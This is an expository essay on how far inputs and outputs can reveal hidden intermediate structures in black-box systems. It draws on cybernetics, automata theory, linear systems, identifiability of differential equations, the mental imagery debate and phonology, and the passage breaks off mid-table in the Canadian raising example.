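# Testing the hidden intermediate structures in models of black-box processes

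## What does it mean to posit a structure inside a black box?

A black box is a system that an investigator studies through its inputs and outputs, without observing what happens between them. The inputs are what the investigator does to the system, and the outputs are what the investigator records the system doing. A calculator with its case screwed shut is a black box to the person using it. A rat in a maze is a black box to a psychologist who can see where it turns but can't observe its nervous system.

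People who study black boxes seldom just record which output followed which input. They also try to explain the outputs by positing intermediate structures. An intermediate structure is anything a model places between input and output for this purpose, such as a stage of processing, a stored state or a level of representation. For example, linguists posit forms of words that no speaker pronounces, and learning theorists have posited strengths of habit. A model with such a structure can fit every recorded output without showing that anything inside the system corresponds to the structure.

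Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) traced the black-box problem to electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box, applies any voltages he likes to its input terminals, observes its output terminals, and has to deduce what he can about the contents. Sometimes the problem arose literally, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight broke and someone had to decide whether to repair or scrap it without opening it. Ashby saw the same problem in a clinician testing a patient with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. According to Petrick's *Building the Black Box*, the cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s, who studied complex systems of humans and machines, took the concept from electronic engineers and used it both as a metaphor and as a physical or mathematical model.

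The philosopher and physicist Mario Bunge then gave the idea a general mathematical form, meant for physical, biological and social systems. In *A General Black Box Theory*, Bunge (1963) called the theory superficial because it ignores the structure of the box, and he built it to show both the powers and the limits of this approach. In *Phenomenological Theories*, he compared a theory's external variables to the dials on a box and its internal or hypothetical variables to the pieces inside. A black box theory has only external variables, so a model with an intermediate structure is not a black box theory by this standard, even when its subject is still a black box.

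Before collecting any data, the investigator has to decide what counts as input and output, because a real system has indefinitely many of both. Ashby called the resulting record a protocol, a list of input and output states in order of time. In one of his examples, the input has two settings, α and β, and the output has four states, f, g, h and j. He sorted seventeen successive entries and found a rule for how the output changed. When the input was at α, for instance, j always followed h. The rule only rearranges the protocol, and Ashby concluded that all knowledge obtainable from a black box comes from re-coding its protocol, "all that, and nothing more". This conclusion holds only for a given set of inputs and outputs. A chemist who finds a system erratic until he takes traces of chloride into account has, in effect, started studying a different box.

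### Two boxes that double and add

Suppose box one doubles a number and then adds 2, while box two adds 1 and then doubles the result. Given 3, box one computes 6 and then returns 8. Box two computes 4 and also returns 8.

| Input | Middle value, box one | Middle value, box two | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 | 22 |

Since 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are equal, boxes one and two give the same output for every input. Two models are input–output equivalent when they give the same outputs, or the same output probabilities, for every input. Agreement on a few inputs is a much weaker condition. A box that squares its input and subtracts 1 also turns 3 into 8, but it turns 4 into 15, while boxes one and two turn 4 into 10. The intermediate values inside boxes one and two are equal only when the input is 1.

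Ashby described a physical pair of the same kind. In one machine, an axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring, and the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. The other is an electrical circuit with an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. If an engineer matches the electrical values to the stiffness, inertia and friction of the mechanical parts and starts both machines from rest, any sequence of settings on the input dial produces the same output readings on both. With the middle of each machine covered, an observer could not tell which was which from any number of such trials.

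A third box could produce the same outputs by adding 5, doubling, and subtracting 8. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* makes the general point that if one algorithm produces a given set of outputs from a given set of inputs, indefinitely many do. Philosophers of psychology call two systems weakly equivalent if only their outputs match, and strongly equivalent if their internal steps match too. Jerry Fodor drew this distinction, and Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) debated it. Automata theory has exact results on how far outputs narrow the range of possible machines.

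### Shorthand or hidden thing

A modeller who writes "6" in the middle of box one may be breaking a calculation into convenient parts, or may be claiming that some part of the box takes the value 6. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) found psychologists confusing these two uses and proposed a separate term for each.

An intervening variable, in their usage, is a quantity that a theorist obtains by a specified manipulation of observable quantities, with no hypothesis about unobserved things or events. Their main example is "habit strength", from the learning theory of Clark Hull. Hull wrote it as a product:

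H = M (1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t the delay before it, t′ the interval between stimulus and response, and N the number of rewarded trials. M sets the upper limit of habit strength, H, and the other letters are constants. Habit strength rises towards this limit as rewards grow larger or more numerous, and falls with either kind of delay. Hull took the measured strength of the animal's response to be a linear function of H, other things being equal. Substituting the right-hand side of the equation for H therefore gives a relation among things an experimenter measures, without any term for habit strength.

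A theorist could also multiply out some of the brackets and name different groups of terms. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 alternative and equivalent sets of intervening variables that one could define this way. On this reading, asking whether habit strength exists means asking whether the four measured quantities affect the response as the equation states. They thought it would be meaningless to accept the data and reject the variable, which leaves only the question of whether the variable is convenient.

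A hypothetical construct involves a claim that something nobody has observed exists or happens. Hull also supplied an example of this, the "fractional anticipatory goal response", which is a part of the animal's response to the goal that it makes before reaching the goal, together with the nerve impulses that this movement sets off. Hull supposed that these events occur in muscles and nerves, though he had not determined where, and an observer might in principle detect them. He could deduce laws of behaviour from the construct, so the laws must be true if the construct is, but true laws do not prove the construct because some other hypothesis might yield the same laws. What the construct contains beyond the laws is its "surplus meaning", a phrase MacCorquodale and Meehl took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

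Their parallel from physics is the kinetic theory of gases. A physicist can hypothesize that a gas consists of small elastic particles and derive from this the law that pressure times volume is constant at a fixed temperature, but cannot derive the hypothesis from the law.

The two models conflict only if the middle value is a hypothetical construct, a real part inside the box. When the input is 3, that part has the value 6 in one model and 4 in the other, and a box with a single intermediate step cannot have both. If the middle value is an intervening variable, "let y stand for 2x" and "let z stand for x + 1" are two ways of grouping the terms of one formula, and both are correct.

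A term can slide from one use to the other without notice. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example was libido. A psychoanalyst might introduce the word as a general name for sexual needs, and a few pages later libido flows, is dammed up and returns to earlier channels. An explanation that depends on damming requires something that can be dammed, and the nervous system contains no fluid-filled pipes. MacCorquodale and Meehl objected that psychoanalysts made claims of existence without saying so, and that these claims conflicted with what anatomists knew. They did not object to libido being unobservable, since that standard would have ruled out a large part of modern science. They also allowed that some undiscovered property of nervous tissue might have the same formal pattern as the hydraulic picture.

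Ashby's example of memory shows how the status of a posit depends on what the observer can see. He described a calculator that produces a 1 or a 2 according to how a spot on a magnetic tape was magnetised, which depended on whether an operator had closed a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape predicts the next output from its current state, but one who cannot see it has to go back to the switch, and will say that the machine has a memory. Ashby concluded that memory is a concept the observer uses to make up for being unable to see part of the system. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, "memory" here is an intervening variable, a summary of past inputs. If the observer also posited a magnetised strip inside the machine, the strip would be a hypothetical construct, and in this case a true one. Realists and instrumentalists disagree about whether a modeller should aim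 for that kind of truth or can settle for a useful fiction.

### Three meanings of "test"

Arguments over whether a hidden structure is testable often go wrong because "test" has three meanings.

The plainest way to refute a model is to compare its predicted outputs with the box's actual outputs. A model on which a box doubles its input and then adds 3 predicts 9 for the input 3. If the box returns 8, the model is false. The failure counts against the model as a whole but doesn't show which part is wrong, and the refuted model has the same middle value, 6, as box one. Even shorthand can be refuted when it connects several outputs. Hull held that the speed of a response, its probability and its resistance to extinction (its persistence once rewards stop) all depend on a single quantity, reaction potential. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that, if so, resistance to extinction and probability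 should be perfectly correlated, apart from measurement error. An experimenter can check this without looking inside the animal.

"Test" can also mean choosing between models within an assumed class. Ashby set an exercise about two boxes that have lost their labels. Each has an input setting α and a dial reading x, and the rules of both are known. In one box the next reading is x + 1 − α, and in the other it is (1 + α)x − 2 + α. With the input held at 0, the first dial goes up by 1 at the next step and the second goes down by 2. With the input held at 1 and the dial at 1, neither dial would move, so the experimenter could not tell the boxes apart. A single step with the input at 0 is enough to identify the box because the experimenter already knows that there are only two candidates.

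The same holds for doubling and adding. Suppose an engineer knows that the box first multiplies by some fixed number and then adds another. Inputs of 0 and 1 return 2 and 4, so the box must multiply by 2 and then add 2, and the middle value for an input of 3 must be 6. Under this assumption, the middle value is identifiable, meaning that the data fix it uniquely. If the engineer also allows boxes that add first, a box that adds 1 and then doubles fits the same outputs equally well, and the middle value is no longer identifiable. It is identifiable only if the engineer assumes the order of the steps, and that assumption needs some ground other than those outputs.

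Critics who call a hidden level untestable usually mean that outputs cannot distinguish the model with that level from rivals that produce the same outputs without it, as long as nobody has given a reason to exclude the rivals. The model may still be easy to refute. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further and concludes that there could be no behavioural evidence for preferring one of the rival algorithms, since by hypothesis they all give the same outputs. This follows if "behavioural evidence" covers only which output goes with which input. But the time a person takes to answer is also behaviour, and two algorithms that give the same answers may take different amounts of time.

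A third sense of "test" is the use of evidence of another kind, such as timing, the effects of damage, and the effects of intervention (setting an internal quantity to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream). Such evidence bears on hypothetical constructs but not on pure shorthand. MacCorquodale and Meehl remarked that B. F. Skinner had nothing to fear from discoveries about inner events because he hypothesised nothing about them. In Ashby's calculator, wiping the tape would change the next output but not the history of the switch, so the two observers' previously equivalent accounts would then lead to different predictions.

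This kind of test also distinguishes the two boxes immediately. If an engineer raises the middle value by 1 when the input is 3, box one returns 9 and box two returns 10. If damage cuts the link between the steps, so that the second step receives 0, box one returns 2 and box two returns 0. Timing is less direct evidence. If doubling takes longer for larger numbers and the two additions take equal time, box two should be slower, because it doubles 4 where box one doubles 3. This inference depends on those assumptions about speed, for which the list of inputs and outputs provides no evidence.

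## How much of the inside do inputs and outputs determine?

Timing, damage and intervention add evidence to a list of inputs and outputs. How much they add depends on what the list alone determines. Mathematicians have answered that question exactly for some kinds of machine, starting with finite-state machines.

A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states and possible inputs. A fixed rule gives the next state from the present state and the input. In the version used here, the output depends only on the present state. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott explicitly treated such machines as black boxes and simplified them further by limiting their outputs to "yes" and "no".

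### Merging states

Two boxes have one button each. The parity box has two states, and each press switches between them. Its display shows whether the number of presses so far is even or odd. The counting box has four states, numbered 0 to 3. Each press moves it up one state, or from 3 back to 0. Its display shows "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3.

| Presses | State of parity box | State of counting box | Display of both |
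|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E | 0 | even |
| 1 | O | 1 | odd |
| 2 | E | 2 | even |
| 3 | O | 3 | odd |
| 4 | E | 0 | even |

Only one of the boxes counts to four, but its extra states don't affect its display, so the two boxes are input–output equivalent. The display runs even, odd, even, odd and so on whether the counting box starts in state 0 or state 2. Two states are indistinguishable when every sequence of inputs gives the same outputs from both, so states 0 and 2 are indistinguishable, and so are 1 and 3.

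*Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) shows how to turn any such machine into the smallest one with the same behaviour by merging each group of indistinguishable states into one state. This works because the same input always takes two indistinguishable states to states that are also indistinguishable. Otherwise, a longer experiment would tell the original two apart. In the counting box, the group {0, 2} always leads to {1, 3} and back again, so the merged machine is the parity box with its states renamed.

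A machine with fewer states than there are groups could not reproduce the outputs, because one state would have to represent two groups, and different groups have different outputs. Calude and colleagues also proved that the smallest machine is unique up to isomorphism, meaning that any two smallest machines differ only in the names of their states.

Myhill-Nerode equivalence, named after the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode, defines a system's states using only its inputs and outputs. Two input histories, such as three presses and seven presses, are equivalent if every possible continuation produces the same outputs after either one. A state is a class of equivalent histories. The parity box has infinitely many possible histories but only two states, one for even numbers of presses and one for odd numbers.

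Some behaviour needs infinitely many classes. A box with buttons A and B might show "equal" whenever both buttons have been pressed the same number of times. If A is three presses ahead, three presses of B bring up "equal", but they don't if A is four ahead. Each possible lead therefore forms its own class, so no machine with finitely many states can behave this way forever.

The number of classes describes the box's behaviour, but the box may have a different number of internal states. The counting box has four. The smallest machine simplifies it by leaving out whether the count is 0 or 2, a detail that isn't needed to predict the outputs. Ashby made this point with multiplication. The rule that odd times odd is odd, and that every other combination is even, omits nearly everything about multiplication, but it is enough to predict whether a product is odd or even.

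### Moore's limits on experiments

In 1956, Edward F. Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. He showed that even an experimenter who has the machine's complete diagram may be unable to work out which state it started in. The machine below has four states, two buttons for input and a lamp for output.

| Position | Lamp | Next position, button L | Next position, button R |
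|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

For any two of these positions, some experiment can tell them apart. Pressing button L distinguishes 1 from 2, and pressing button R distinguishes 1 from 3. But suppose the machine is in position 1 and the experimenter has only this one machine. The lamp is off, which rules out position 4. If he presses L, the lamp comes on, which rules out 2 as the starting position, but a machine that started in 3 would now also be in position 4. If he presses R instead, the lamp stays off, which rules out 3, but a machine that started in 2 would now also be in position 3. In both cases he knows the machine's current position, but no further experiment can reveal where it started, because the two remaining starting positions lead to the same current position.

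With two copies in the same position, an experimenter could press L on one and R on the other and get the answer. Ashby described the same difficulty in animals that learn, since no manipulation can return a trained animal to its untrained state. Psychologists avoid the problem by using a new animal, which works as long as they are studying the species and not the individual.

Moore's other limit applies when the experimenter has no diagram. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that a further experiment would distinguish from it. Suppose the display of a one-button box has alternated correctly for a thousand presses. The box may be the parity box, or it may be one with 1,001 states that sticks at "even" from the thousandth press onwards, in which case the next press will show the difference. However many presses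 the experimenter tries, a larger machine of this kind also fits the results.

Fields (2012) pointed out in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that, under this result, finite observations can put a lower bound on the number of states but never an upper bound. If the display shows "even" at one moment and "odd" at another, the box has at least two states, and no later observation will reduce that number. But no finite record can show that it has only two. Fields added that the theorem still lets experimenters adopt the two-state model and design experiments around it, as long as they don't claim that observation has shown the model to be complete.

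If the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states, a few readings can be enough to predict all later ones. Suppose he knows that a one-button box has at most four states, and he sees "even, odd, even, odd, even". The five readings come from five successive states, at most four of which can be different, so the box has returned to an earlier state and must keep repeating the same alternating pattern. The counting box and the parity box would both give these readings, so the experiment identifies the smallest machine that behaves this way but not which of the two boxes he is testing.

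*Automata, experiments with*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives a general bound. In a machine with r states, all distinguishable, an experiment of length r − 1 is enough to tell any two apart, and no smaller number works for every machine. This is because the first reading sorts the states into at least two groups, and each further reading must split at least one group until every state is in its own group. If one reading split no group, no later reading could split one either.

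Most machines are much easier than the worst case that bound covers. For almost all machines with r states, an experiment of length at most log_m log_p r + 4 can distinguish between two candidate starting states, where m is the number of possible inputs and p the number of possible outputs. That is about eight steps for a machine with two possible inputs, two possible outputs and a million states. But without a limit on the number of states, no algorithm can identify every machine, even if the experimenter can reset the box between trials.

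### Rewiring and changes of coordinates

The states of the smallest machine still carry no information about the parts that realise them or how those parts connect. Ashby's example was a circuit that should conduct only when relays X and Y are both energised. An engineer can wire one contact from each relay in series, or use any of indefinitely many other networks, as Claude Shannon had shown. Ashby concluded that studying a black box identifies its mechanism only "up to an isomorphism".

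Even whether two parts interact can depend on the variables used to describe them. Ashby gave a pair of equations in which x and y affect each other. If one records x − y and x + y instead, neither quantity affects the other. Physicists routinely use this change of variables to simplify the equations of vibrating systems.

Linear systems show exactly what such a change alters. Let x(t) be a list of internal quantities at time t, u(t) the input and y(t) the output, with

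x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),  y(t) = Cx(t).

The matrices A, B and C are tables of fixed numbers. A gives the effect of the internal quantities on one another, B the effect of the input on them, and C their effect on the output. Now describe the inside by new quantities z = Tx, where T is any invertible matrix, so that one can always recover x from z. Substituting x = T⁻¹z gives a system of the same form, with the matrices

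A′ = TAT⁻¹,  B′ = TB,  C′ = CT⁻¹.

Every input produces the same output as before, provided the starting state changes in the same way. The invariants include the numbers CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, which are the outputs at successive steps after a single pulse of input. They survive because each T meets a T⁻¹ and cancels:

C′(A′)ᵏB′ = CT⁻¹ · TAᵏT⁻¹ · TB = CAᵏB.

For a system that starts at rest, these numbers fix the output for every possible input.

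As an example, take a model with two stores that exchange material:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 0.2x₂(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.2x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t)
y(t) = x₁(t)

Setting p = x₁ − x₂ and q = x₁ + x₂ turns it into a model with two stores that have no contact with each other:

p(t+1) = 0.3p(t) + u(t)
q(t+1) = 0.7q(t) + u(t)
y(t) = ½p(t) + ½q(t)

A pulse of one unit gives the outputs 1, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.185 in both models, so the outputs alone can't establish that the stores exchange material. But both models have the same decay factors, 0.3 and 0.7. These are the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which its basic patterns of activity shrink at each step, and changing coordinates can't alter them.

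Inputs and outputs reveal an eigenvalue, however, only if the input can set off the corresponding pattern and that pattern affects the output. A modeller could add a third store that the input never reaches and that never affects the output, and give it any decay factor. As with finite-state machines, the solution is to remove whatever makes no difference to the input-output behaviour. Any two linear models of the same behaviour that use the smallest possible number of internal quantities differ only by an invertible T.

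### Parameters and functions

Scientists often start with equations whose form is settled and want to find the parameter values. In 1970, Richard Bellman and Karl Johan Åström introduced the term "structural identifiability" for the question of whether perfect data would determine those values. Noisy or limited data cause further problems, but even perfect measurements can't determine a parameter that isn't structurally identifiable.

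Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, gave a small case with two interacting quantities. Writing X′ for the rate of change of X, the model is

X₁′ = −aX₁ + bX₂,  X₂′ = cX₁ − dX₂,

and an observer can measure only X₁. To see what the measurements determine, one removes X₂ from the equations. Solving the left-hand equation for X₂, differentiating and substituting leaves

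X₁″ + (a + d)X₁′ + (ad − bc)X₁ = 0.

The data therefore determine a + d and ad − bc, but none of the four parameters separately. If the observer already knows d, they can work out a and the product bc, but not b or c individually. The curve for X₁ can be exactly the same with b = 2 and c = 3 as with b = 1 and c = 6. Halving b while doubling c is another change of coordinates. It only doubles the scale of X₂, whose units are arbitrary because nobody has measured it. If the observer also knew the starting value of X₂, and it wasn't zero, they could fix the scale and recover both b and c.

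Loman and colleagues extended the analysis from unknown numbers to unknown functions, which modellers now often fit by putting a neural network inside a differential equation. In their simplest example, a substance X activates its own production at an unknown rate f(X) and decays at an unknown rate d, so that X′ = f(X) − dX. Although X is fully observed, neither f nor d is identifiable, because raising d by 1 and adding X to f(X) leaves the equation unchanged.

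With two quantities, the result depends on which one the observer measures. In another of their models,

X₁′ = f(X₂) − cX₁,  X₂′ = X₁ − dX₂.

Measuring only X₂ determines c + d and f(X₂) − cdX₂. Decay rates of 0.6 and 0.5 then fit as well as 0.8 and 0.3 if 0.06X₂ is added to f. Measuring only X₁ determines f, c and d, provided that f is locally invertible and not a straight line, and that d isn't zero. This is a little surprising, because f acts on X₂, which isn't measured in this case.

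Loman and colleagues checked both cases on simulated data from eight starting conditions and compared the 25 best fits. When X₁ was measured, all of these fits recovered the true f. When X₂ was measured, the recovered functions differed from one another, each roughly the true f plus a straight line, and the model's predictions for X₁ were wrong. The fitted curves for X₂ matched the data just as well, so these errors could not be detected from the fit.

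Extra assumptions can determine what the data leave open. If the modeller has reason to think that both quantities decay at the same rate, then c + d determines that rate, and f follows even when X₂ is the only quantity measured. An assumption also helps in the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey when both species are observed but their interaction term is unknown. A change in the prey's growth rate can't be absorbed into the interaction term, as d was absorbed into f above, because the interaction must vanish when either species is absent, and the compensating term would remain when there are no predators.

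However, a function can be unidentifiable even when it is the only unknown function in the model. Suppose X₁′ = f(X₂) − X₁ and X₂′ = (X₁ − 1)X₂, and only X₁ is observed. Stretching f horizontally by any factor and multiplying X₂ by the same factor leaves X₁ unchanged, so observing X₁ cannot determine f. The number of unknown functions is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's internal structure can be recovered.

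### Pictures or propositions

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about what happens when a person pictures something like a living room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes the experience of imagery from hypothetical picture-like representations in the mind, and the dispute was over the representations. Imagery theorists such as Allan Paivio held that people store visual information in a separate, spatial form. Propositional theorists, among them Zenon Pylyshyn, held that people store it in the same abstract format as verbal information. A proposition in this sense can be true or false, is constructed according to rules, and isn't tied to the wording of any sentence.

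In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour could not settle whether mental images are pictures or propositions. Anderson had himself defended propositions, but he began by showing that the standard objections to pictures failed. Pylyshyn had pointed out that people can call up an image directly from a phrase like "my living room", without searching through stored pictures, and that when they forget part of an image, they lose a meaningful part. He concluded that an image must already be interpreted, unlike a mere picture.

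Anderson answered with a deliberately crude picture theory. It stores images as grids of coloured dots and verbal memories as strings of words, with links between the two. It represents a chess position as several overlapping grids, one with a label recording that the knight attacks the king. Because the labels link directly to the grids, the theory predicts direct recall, which had been offered as evidence against picture theories.

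He argued more generally that no one can evaluate a claim about a representation without specifying the processes that operate on it. If theorists can choose any processes they like, very different representations can yield identical predictions. Suppose a function f turns each mental picture into exactly one set of propositions, and f⁻¹ turns the propositions back into the picture. If the picture theory has a process P, such as rotating an image, the propositional theory can have the process fPf⁻¹, which has the same form as TAT⁻¹ in the linear case. Its effect is the same as converting the propositions to a picture, rotating it and converting the result back. If theorists also translate the steps for perceiving and responding in this way, the two theories agree on every response.

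Anderson thought parsimony and efficiency might help decide whether people have separate visual and verbal codes or a single abstract one. But he concluded that without decisive physiological data, no one could establish whether a representation is pictorial or propositional.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion. One of the five fallacies he listed was the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. This assumption seems to me to be the weak point of the argument.

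A picture of a cat beside a dog must show which side the cat is on, but the proposition that the cat is beside the dog doesn't specify a side. Many pictures therefore correspond to one proposition, so no function can recover the right picture from it. An experimenter could ask people which side the cat was on, and those who had stored only the proposition could not answer. In Myhill and Nerode's terms, the two theories differ in which histories they treat as equivalent.

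A propositional theorist can respond by adding "on the left" to what people store, which makes the function invertible again. Experiments can therefore show which distinctions a representation preserves, but they can't settle its format as long as both sides can adjust their theories to preserve the same distinctions. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional theory deserves equal credibility merely because it can account for data that support images. This is a fair complaint about how to weigh theories, but in making it Hayes-Roth accepts that their predictions can match.

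Pylyshyn, who also disputed Anderson's conclusion, agreed that the proper subject of analysis is the pair of a representation and a process. This offers another way to resist the mimicry. If theorists must commit to a short list of basic processes before seeing the data, and use the same list for every task, fPf⁻¹ may not be on it. The argument then depends on what justifies the list, much as recovering f in the equations above depended on what justified equal decay rates. Adding response times to the outputs also makes mimicry harder, although a step-by-step process can sometimes reproduce the timing of a parallel one.

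### Which claims are testable this way

In each of these cases, we can take a stated class of possible models and group together those that are input–output equivalent. Some claims about the inside are true of every model in a group or of none. These claims concern invariants, and inputs and outputs can test them. Examples are the claim that a box has at least two states, and the claim that a linear system, described with as few internal quantities as possible, has decay factors of 0.3 and 0.7. Other claims are true of some models in a group and false of others, so no list of inputs and outputs, however long, can count for or against them. These include the claims that the box counts to four and that the two stores exchange material, as well as claims about the order of doubling and adding or the numbering of the hidden units in a neural network.

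A finite experiment may be unable to settle even a claim about an invariant unless the investigator assumes a limit on the size of the box. The groups also depend on the class of models the investigator started with, so two people who disagree about whether a hidden structure is testable may just have different classes in mind.

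## Why do many-to-many mappings and local conditioning weaken the inference from output to process?

The finite-state machines and linear systems described so far follow fixed rules, so a given internal state always produces the same output. With many of the hidden units that scientists posit, however, one unit may produce several outputs, and several units may produce the same one. Baković, Heinz and Rawski (2022), in *Phonological Abstractness in the Mental Lexicon*, give an example from English. Most North Americans pronounce the t of "batter" and the d of "sadder" as the same sound, a quick tap of the tongue that linguists call a flap. A flap can therefore come from either t or d, and a t can be pronounced either as a flap or, as in "bat", as an ordinary t.

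A many-to-many mapping makes it harder to infer which unit produced an output. How much harder depends on why the outputs vary. More observations help if the variation is random, but they may not help if the outputs vary with the unit's immediate context, which is called local conditioning. In that case, recording the context can be enough to identify the unit.

### Random variation

Suppose a box contains either unit A or unit B, each of which outputs either s or t. A outputs s with probability 0.6, and B does so with probability 0.4. An observer who starts with even odds sees a single s. A produces this output 1.5 times as often as B does, so the odds are now 1.5 to 1 in favour of A. This is weak evidence, since someone who bet on A after every such observation would lose two times in five.

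Each further s multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each t divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of s over t matters. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the surplus k must satisfy 1.5ᵏ = 20, which gives k = ln 20 / ln 1.5, or about 7.4. If the box does contain A, ten outputs include six s and four t on average, a surplus of 0.2 per output. The observer therefore needs about 7.4 / 0.2 = 37 outputs. In terms of the average gain in log odds per output,

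n = ln 20 / (0.6 ln 1.5 − 0.4 ln 1.5) ≈ 3.00 / 0.081 ≈ 37.

Individual runs vary a good deal around this average. In roughly one run in ten, 37 outputs from A would still favour B. An observer who continues until the odds pass 20 to 1 needs a surplus of eight, because seven gives only 17 to 1, and reaching eight takes 40 outputs on average. The number of outputs needed also rises steeply as the units become more alike, from 37 to about 3,700 when the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49.

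All of this assumes that the outputs are independent and that the same unit produced all of them. If the box chooses between A and B separately for each output, evidence about any one choice doesn't accumulate, and each s favours A by 1.5 to 1 however many others the observer has seen.

The calculation also assumes that the probabilities are known. Suppose a box that chooses afresh each time gives s half the time, with no pattern in the order. It may be choosing equally between two units that give s with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, or between two with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It may also have just one unit, which gives s half the time. The record looks the same in all three cases, but an s favours A by 1.5 to 1 in the first and by 9 to 1 in the second, and there is no A in the third. The strength of the inference therefore comes from the model and can't be checked against the outputs.

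### Variation with context

Now suppose that nothing is random, but each unit's output depends on its context.

| Unit | Output in context 1 | Output in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | s | t |
| B | t | s |

If the contexts are equally common and nobody records them, A and B each give s half the time, so no number of outputs changes the odds between them. If the observer records the context, the units behave the same way, but one output is enough to tell them apart, because only A gives s in context 1.

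Between these extremes, an observer may know how common the contexts are without knowing which one held on each occasion. If context 1 occurs 70% of the time, A gives s with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about nine outputs on average. But this depends on having the frequencies right. If context 2 is the common one, a box containing A mostly gives t, and the observer becomes increasingly confident that it contains B.

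Recording the context doesn't help when both units give the same output in that context. Linguists call this neutralisation. Suppose the box has a context 3 in which both A and B give s. An observer who sees s and knows that the context was 3 learns nothing about the unit. If context 3 makes up 90% of occasions, the observer waits ten outputs on average for an informative one. A unit that occurs only in context 3 can't be identified from its outputs.

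Baković and colleagues describe an example from Kerewe, a Bantu language of Tanzania, using data from a textbook by David Odden. The verb stem begins with p in the infinitive *kupaamba* ("to adorn") and with h in *kuhiiga* ("to hunt"). But after the prefix *m*, both stems begin with p, as in *mpaamba* ("I habitually adorn") and *mpiiga* ("I habitually hunt"). Someone who had heard only *mpiiga* could not tell whether its stem begins with p or h in the infinitive.

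The infinitives also show which direction the rule must take. If speakers store "hunt" with an h and change h to p after m, they produce all the correct forms. If they stored it with a p and changed p to h everywhere else, they would also say *kuhaamba* for "adorn", and they don't. So a firm inference is still possible when a difference is neutralised in one context, provided that the same unit also appears in another context where the difference survives.

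Whether two outputs are the same can depend on how finely someone measures them. German speakers are said to turn a final d into t, so that *Rad* ("wheel") and *Rat* ("advice") sound alike. Since the 1980s, phoneticians have reported small but systematic differences between such pairs, called incomplete neutralisation. Nelson and Heinz, in *The blueprint model of production*, note that critics have often used these differences to attack the idea that speakers manipulate discrete symbols.

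Nelson and Heinz answer with a model that keeps the symbols discrete. In the usual account, phonological rules (those that govern a language's sound patterns) first change the stored word, and the process that produces physical sound receives only the result. In their blueprint model, that process has access to both the stored word and the rules, so it can leave a trace of the original d. A finer measurement may therefore identify the stored word without establishing how the trace reached the sound.

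### Plural endings without a hidden form

So far, the hidden unit has been hard to identify, but the model still needed it. A more basic problem arises when someone can write a rule that maps context to output without a hidden unit.

Regular English plurals have three spoken endings: s in "cats", z in "dogs", and a short vowel followed by z in "horses". A linguist may posit a single hidden ending, z, and two rules. One inserts a vowel between the z and a preceding hissing sound, such as s or sh. The other turns z into s after a voiceless consonant (one made without vibrating the vocal folds), such as t, k or p.

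| Step | "cats" | "dogs" | "horses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored form | kæt + z | dɔg + z | hɔrs + z |
| Insert a vowel | kætz | dɔgz | hɔrsɪz |
| Change z to s | kæts | dɔgz | hɔrsɪz |

The insertion must come before the change to s. Otherwise, the voiceless s at the end of "horse" would change the plural z to s, producing *hɔrss* and then the incorrect *hɔrsɪs*. The derivation of "cats" passes through an intermediate form, *kætz*, that no speaker pronounces.

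But a shorter rule gives the same ending for every noun, including newly invented ones. It adds ɪz after a hissing sound, s after any other voiceless consonant, and z otherwise. This rule needs only the last sound of the noun and has no hidden z, ordering or intermediate form. The endings alone therefore can't show that speakers use the longer procedure.

Linguists accept the shorter kind of description for some endings. In Korean, the suffix that marks a sentence's subject is *ka* after a vowel and *i* after a consonant. Baković and colleagues argue that Korean speakers simply store both, since no other part of the language has the same alternation. In English, the same three endings recur in possessives and in verbs ("hits", "digs", "passes"), so one pair of rules can replace several separate lists. This argument for the English rules relies on simplicity, and treating simplicity as evidence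 needs its own defence.

### "Writer" and "rider"

A pair of words from Canadian English seems to be much stronger evidence for an intermediate form. Many Canadians have two versions of the vowel in "ride". Before a voiceless consonant, as in "write" or "knife", the vowel starts with the tongue higher in the mouth (ʌɪ in phonetic symbols). Elsewhere, as in "ride" or "knives", it starts lower (aɪ). Linguists call this pattern Canadian raising.

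The same speakers pronounce both t and d as a flap (ɾ) between vowels after a stressed syllable. This makes the middle consonants of "writer" and "rider" identical, but only "writer" has the raised vowel.

In the standard analysis, speakers store "writer" with a t, as "write" plus an ending, and "rider" with a d, as "ride" plus the same ending. Raising applies before flapping.

| Step | "writer" | "rider" |
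|---|---|---|
| Stored form | raɪt + ər | raɪd + ər |
| Raising | rʌɪtər | raɪdər |
| Flapping | rʌɪɾər | raɪɾər |

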